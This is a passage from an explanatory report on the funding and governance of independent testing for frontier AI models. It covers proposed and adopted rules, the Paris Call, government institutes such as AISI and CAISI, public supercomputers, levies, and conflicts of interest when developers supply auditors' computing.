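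Anthropic proposed stricter rules in June, for developers that train a model using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The word "hire" suggests that the developer would pay. Anthropic (2026) also says that Congress could take over the licensing of evaluators from the states.

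*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law in November, including testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, and the evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Risk assessments would also cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which the European code mostly leaves out until they are released.

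Another of Amodei's ideas could reduce the computing testers need at any one time, although supplying it isn't one of the five principles. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. If testers had the model for 60 of those days, the 24-billion-token test would need fewer than 280,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first, which would raise the rate to about 1.2 million tokens a minute.

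Congress has passed little AI legislation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and might pass a bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly. If a law copied only the headings of Amodei's outline, it would give testers the right to test but would not guarantee them the computers they need.

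thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different worry. He notes that the major developers already test their models and use third parties, and doubts that a legal duty to do the same would have much effect unless bad results have consequences. More computing would produce better evidence, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### International pledges

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Next Web reports that the text limits this testing to "where appropriate", so a company can refuse a test it considers inappropriate and still comply. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed.

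The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list results that aren't sensitive. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The directory could still save computing by helping other testers avoid repeating work.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who tests | Computing for testers |
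|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The developer, plus outsiders it appoints | "Adequate" budget from the developer |
| EU regulation on evaluations | Binding | The Commission or its experts | The Commission can set minimum capacity |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer, plus outsiders if it wants them | None for testers; a public cluster is planned |
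| White House Accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator | None reported |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | At least one independent evaluator | None reported; the developer hires the evaluator |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | Agencies, licensed third parties and embedded evaluators | Not among the five principles |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Independent testers, "where appropriate" | None reported |

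### What government institutes have

Government institutes avoid one conflict of interest because taxpayers fund them. Britain's AISI is probably the best known. The government put £100 million into its forerunner in 2023, enough at today's prices for roughly 2,000 hacking tests of 24 billion tokens each, so the cost of tokens is unlikely to be AISI's main constraint. It also has to pay specialists, build new tests and get access to unreleased models, and funding doesn't guarantee that access.

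AISI has been good at hiring, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter cite it as an example to follow. They say it sought out candidates in person, even in California, and offered technical staff much more than normal government pay. In July 2025, before the Commission had its new regulation on evaluations, they wanted the EU to do the same and to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole AI Act. The AI Office needs such staff because it can demand a model's weights and must be able to examine them.

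In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased American ones, no matter how many chips it has.

### Universities and public machines

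Universities led AI research a decade ago. Hatheway writes that private owners now hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. The academics who remain often rely on companies for computing, and she thinks this affects the questions they ask.

Her article is an opinion piece, and the 80% it counts as privately owned includes cloud companies that rent chips to anyone, so outside testers can use some of that computing. A university group could rent two 80 GB cards and repeat the lie-detection experiment for about $10, but it couldn't afford the $840,000 to $1.3 million needed to run 32 H100s for a year to study Kimi K3. The gap in access is widest for long projects on the largest models, which need steady access to many chips.

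Public supercomputers can fill some of that gap. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips with 96 GB of fast memory each. Kimi K3's weights would fit on 17 of them, and 24 would leave room for long texts:

24 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 0.4% of the machine

A week on 24 chips would cost $12,000 to $18,000 at H100 rental rates. A national machine could reserve 1% of its time for auditors and let two such projects run all year, with little effect on scientists in other fields.

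The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot programme in January 2024. It offers researchers and teachers at American institutions time on public machines, along with computing and model credits donated by companies. The donors have included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models an auditor might want to examine. Researchers apply by proposing a project, so an auditor competes with people who want to study proteins or the climate.

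Neither programme gives access to closed models, so public machines are useful mainly for testing open-weight models and for building and rehearsing tests of closed models before the few days when a developer allows access.

### Countries without their own data centres

In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed a statement calling for mandatory testing of frontier models. They want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate models, so that the gap between countries doesn't widen, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories include the leaders of Kenya and Kazakhstan but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The statement doesn't create an institution or a testing programme.

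A country doesn't always need its own AI data centre to test a model. Evaluators in Nairobi can rent chips abroad at the same hourly rate as evaluators in London, though the bill takes up much more of a smaller budget. Some locally important work is also very cheap. The experiments on detectors for Kazakh text would cost at most $27 on rented chips.

Evaluators who rely on foreign machines have less control. A government may not want to send police files or hospital records to a cloud company in another country, and a foreign host can raise its prices or stop serving them. But a new data centre in Kenya would do little to help Kenyan evaluators test closed models if developers share those models only with selected American organisations. The evaluators would gain more from a guaranteed place in a shared international test, with a fixed number of tokens and the right to bring their own questions.

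### Four ways to pay

| Source of the computing | Example of the cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Up to $55,200 for 480 long hacking attempts | Weak if the developer also picks the tester and sets the cap | Fast, because the model is already running |
| Levy on developers | 0.1% of $500 million in revenue is $500,000 a year | Better, if a public body hands out the money | Slow to start, because it needs a law |
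| Public machines | $12,000 to $18,000 for a week with Kimi K3 | Good for open-weight models | Years to build, then an application for each project |
| Research credits | Little for the donor | Weak, because the donor can stop giving | Fast |

Developers can easily afford the computing for outside tests. The hacking test would add at most 0.2% to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, and the $400,000 of credits that investigators used at OpenAI would add 1% to 1.4%. Credits also cost a developer less than their list price, which includes the developer's profit. In the last weeks before a launch, the lost computing time may matter more to the company than the money.

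A levy could pay for things that computing credits can't, such as the staff who build new tests and the unpublished software flaws that some tests need. Half a million dollars a year from one developer would cover a few specialists or a handful of such flaws. A levy would also let testers choose what to work on without asking each company for a donation.

Whoever pays for the testing, the developer of a closed model has to provide access to it. The fastest workable arrangement is probably for developers to supply the computing to test their own models, under fixed rules, and for public money to cover the testers' salaries. Publicly funded computers could then be used to test open-weight models, whose developers may be abroad or have no interest in paying for an audit.

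### Does free computing compromise the auditor?

Critics of private AI auditors often point to accounting, where firms have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics conclude only government regulation will work. An auditor that relies on a developer for its machines could face similar pressure to please that developer.

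The European code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, yet it requires the developer to supply the evaluator's resources. Both rules can be met if the developer provides only what the test needs and the evaluator could keep operating without the contract. Credits that can be used only to test one model fit this description well, while those an organisation can spend on its own research are closer to income.

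In October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public funding, including some from AISI. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of the model's architecture, but METR may object publicly.

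Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR seems to meet the financial requirement easily, but its operational independence is less clear because the team couldn't do this work without Anthropic's computers.

Other evaluators are in a weaker position. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, which reviews the risks of chemical and biological weapons, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort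 on new safeguards. That seems a much larger conflict of interest than a few hundred thousand dollars of free tokens.

The European Commission's regulation is stricter about such ties. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether the expert shares staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract in the previous 12 months with any developer, not just the one under evaluation. METR's agreement with Anthropic could therefore count against it if the Commission wanted help with an OpenAI model. The rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, which is useful because the people who know most about testing these models have often worked with the companies that make them.

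A closed model runs only on its developer's computing, so auditors can't become more independent by refusing to use it. The practical danger is that the developer will watch the tests, slow them down, or end them if it dislikes the results. A contract can prevent much of this by setting the number of tokens, the rate limit and the end date before the work starts, and by barring the developer from reading the tests. If the audit report also states how much computing the developer supplied, readers can judge whether a test that found no problems was large enough to detect them.

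Letting developers choose their own evaluators is a harder problem to solve by contract. NDTV reports concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and a developer that can pick its evaluator has little need to limit that evaluator's tokens. If a regulator chose from a list of licensed evaluators, the developer could still supply the machines but couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with the next job.
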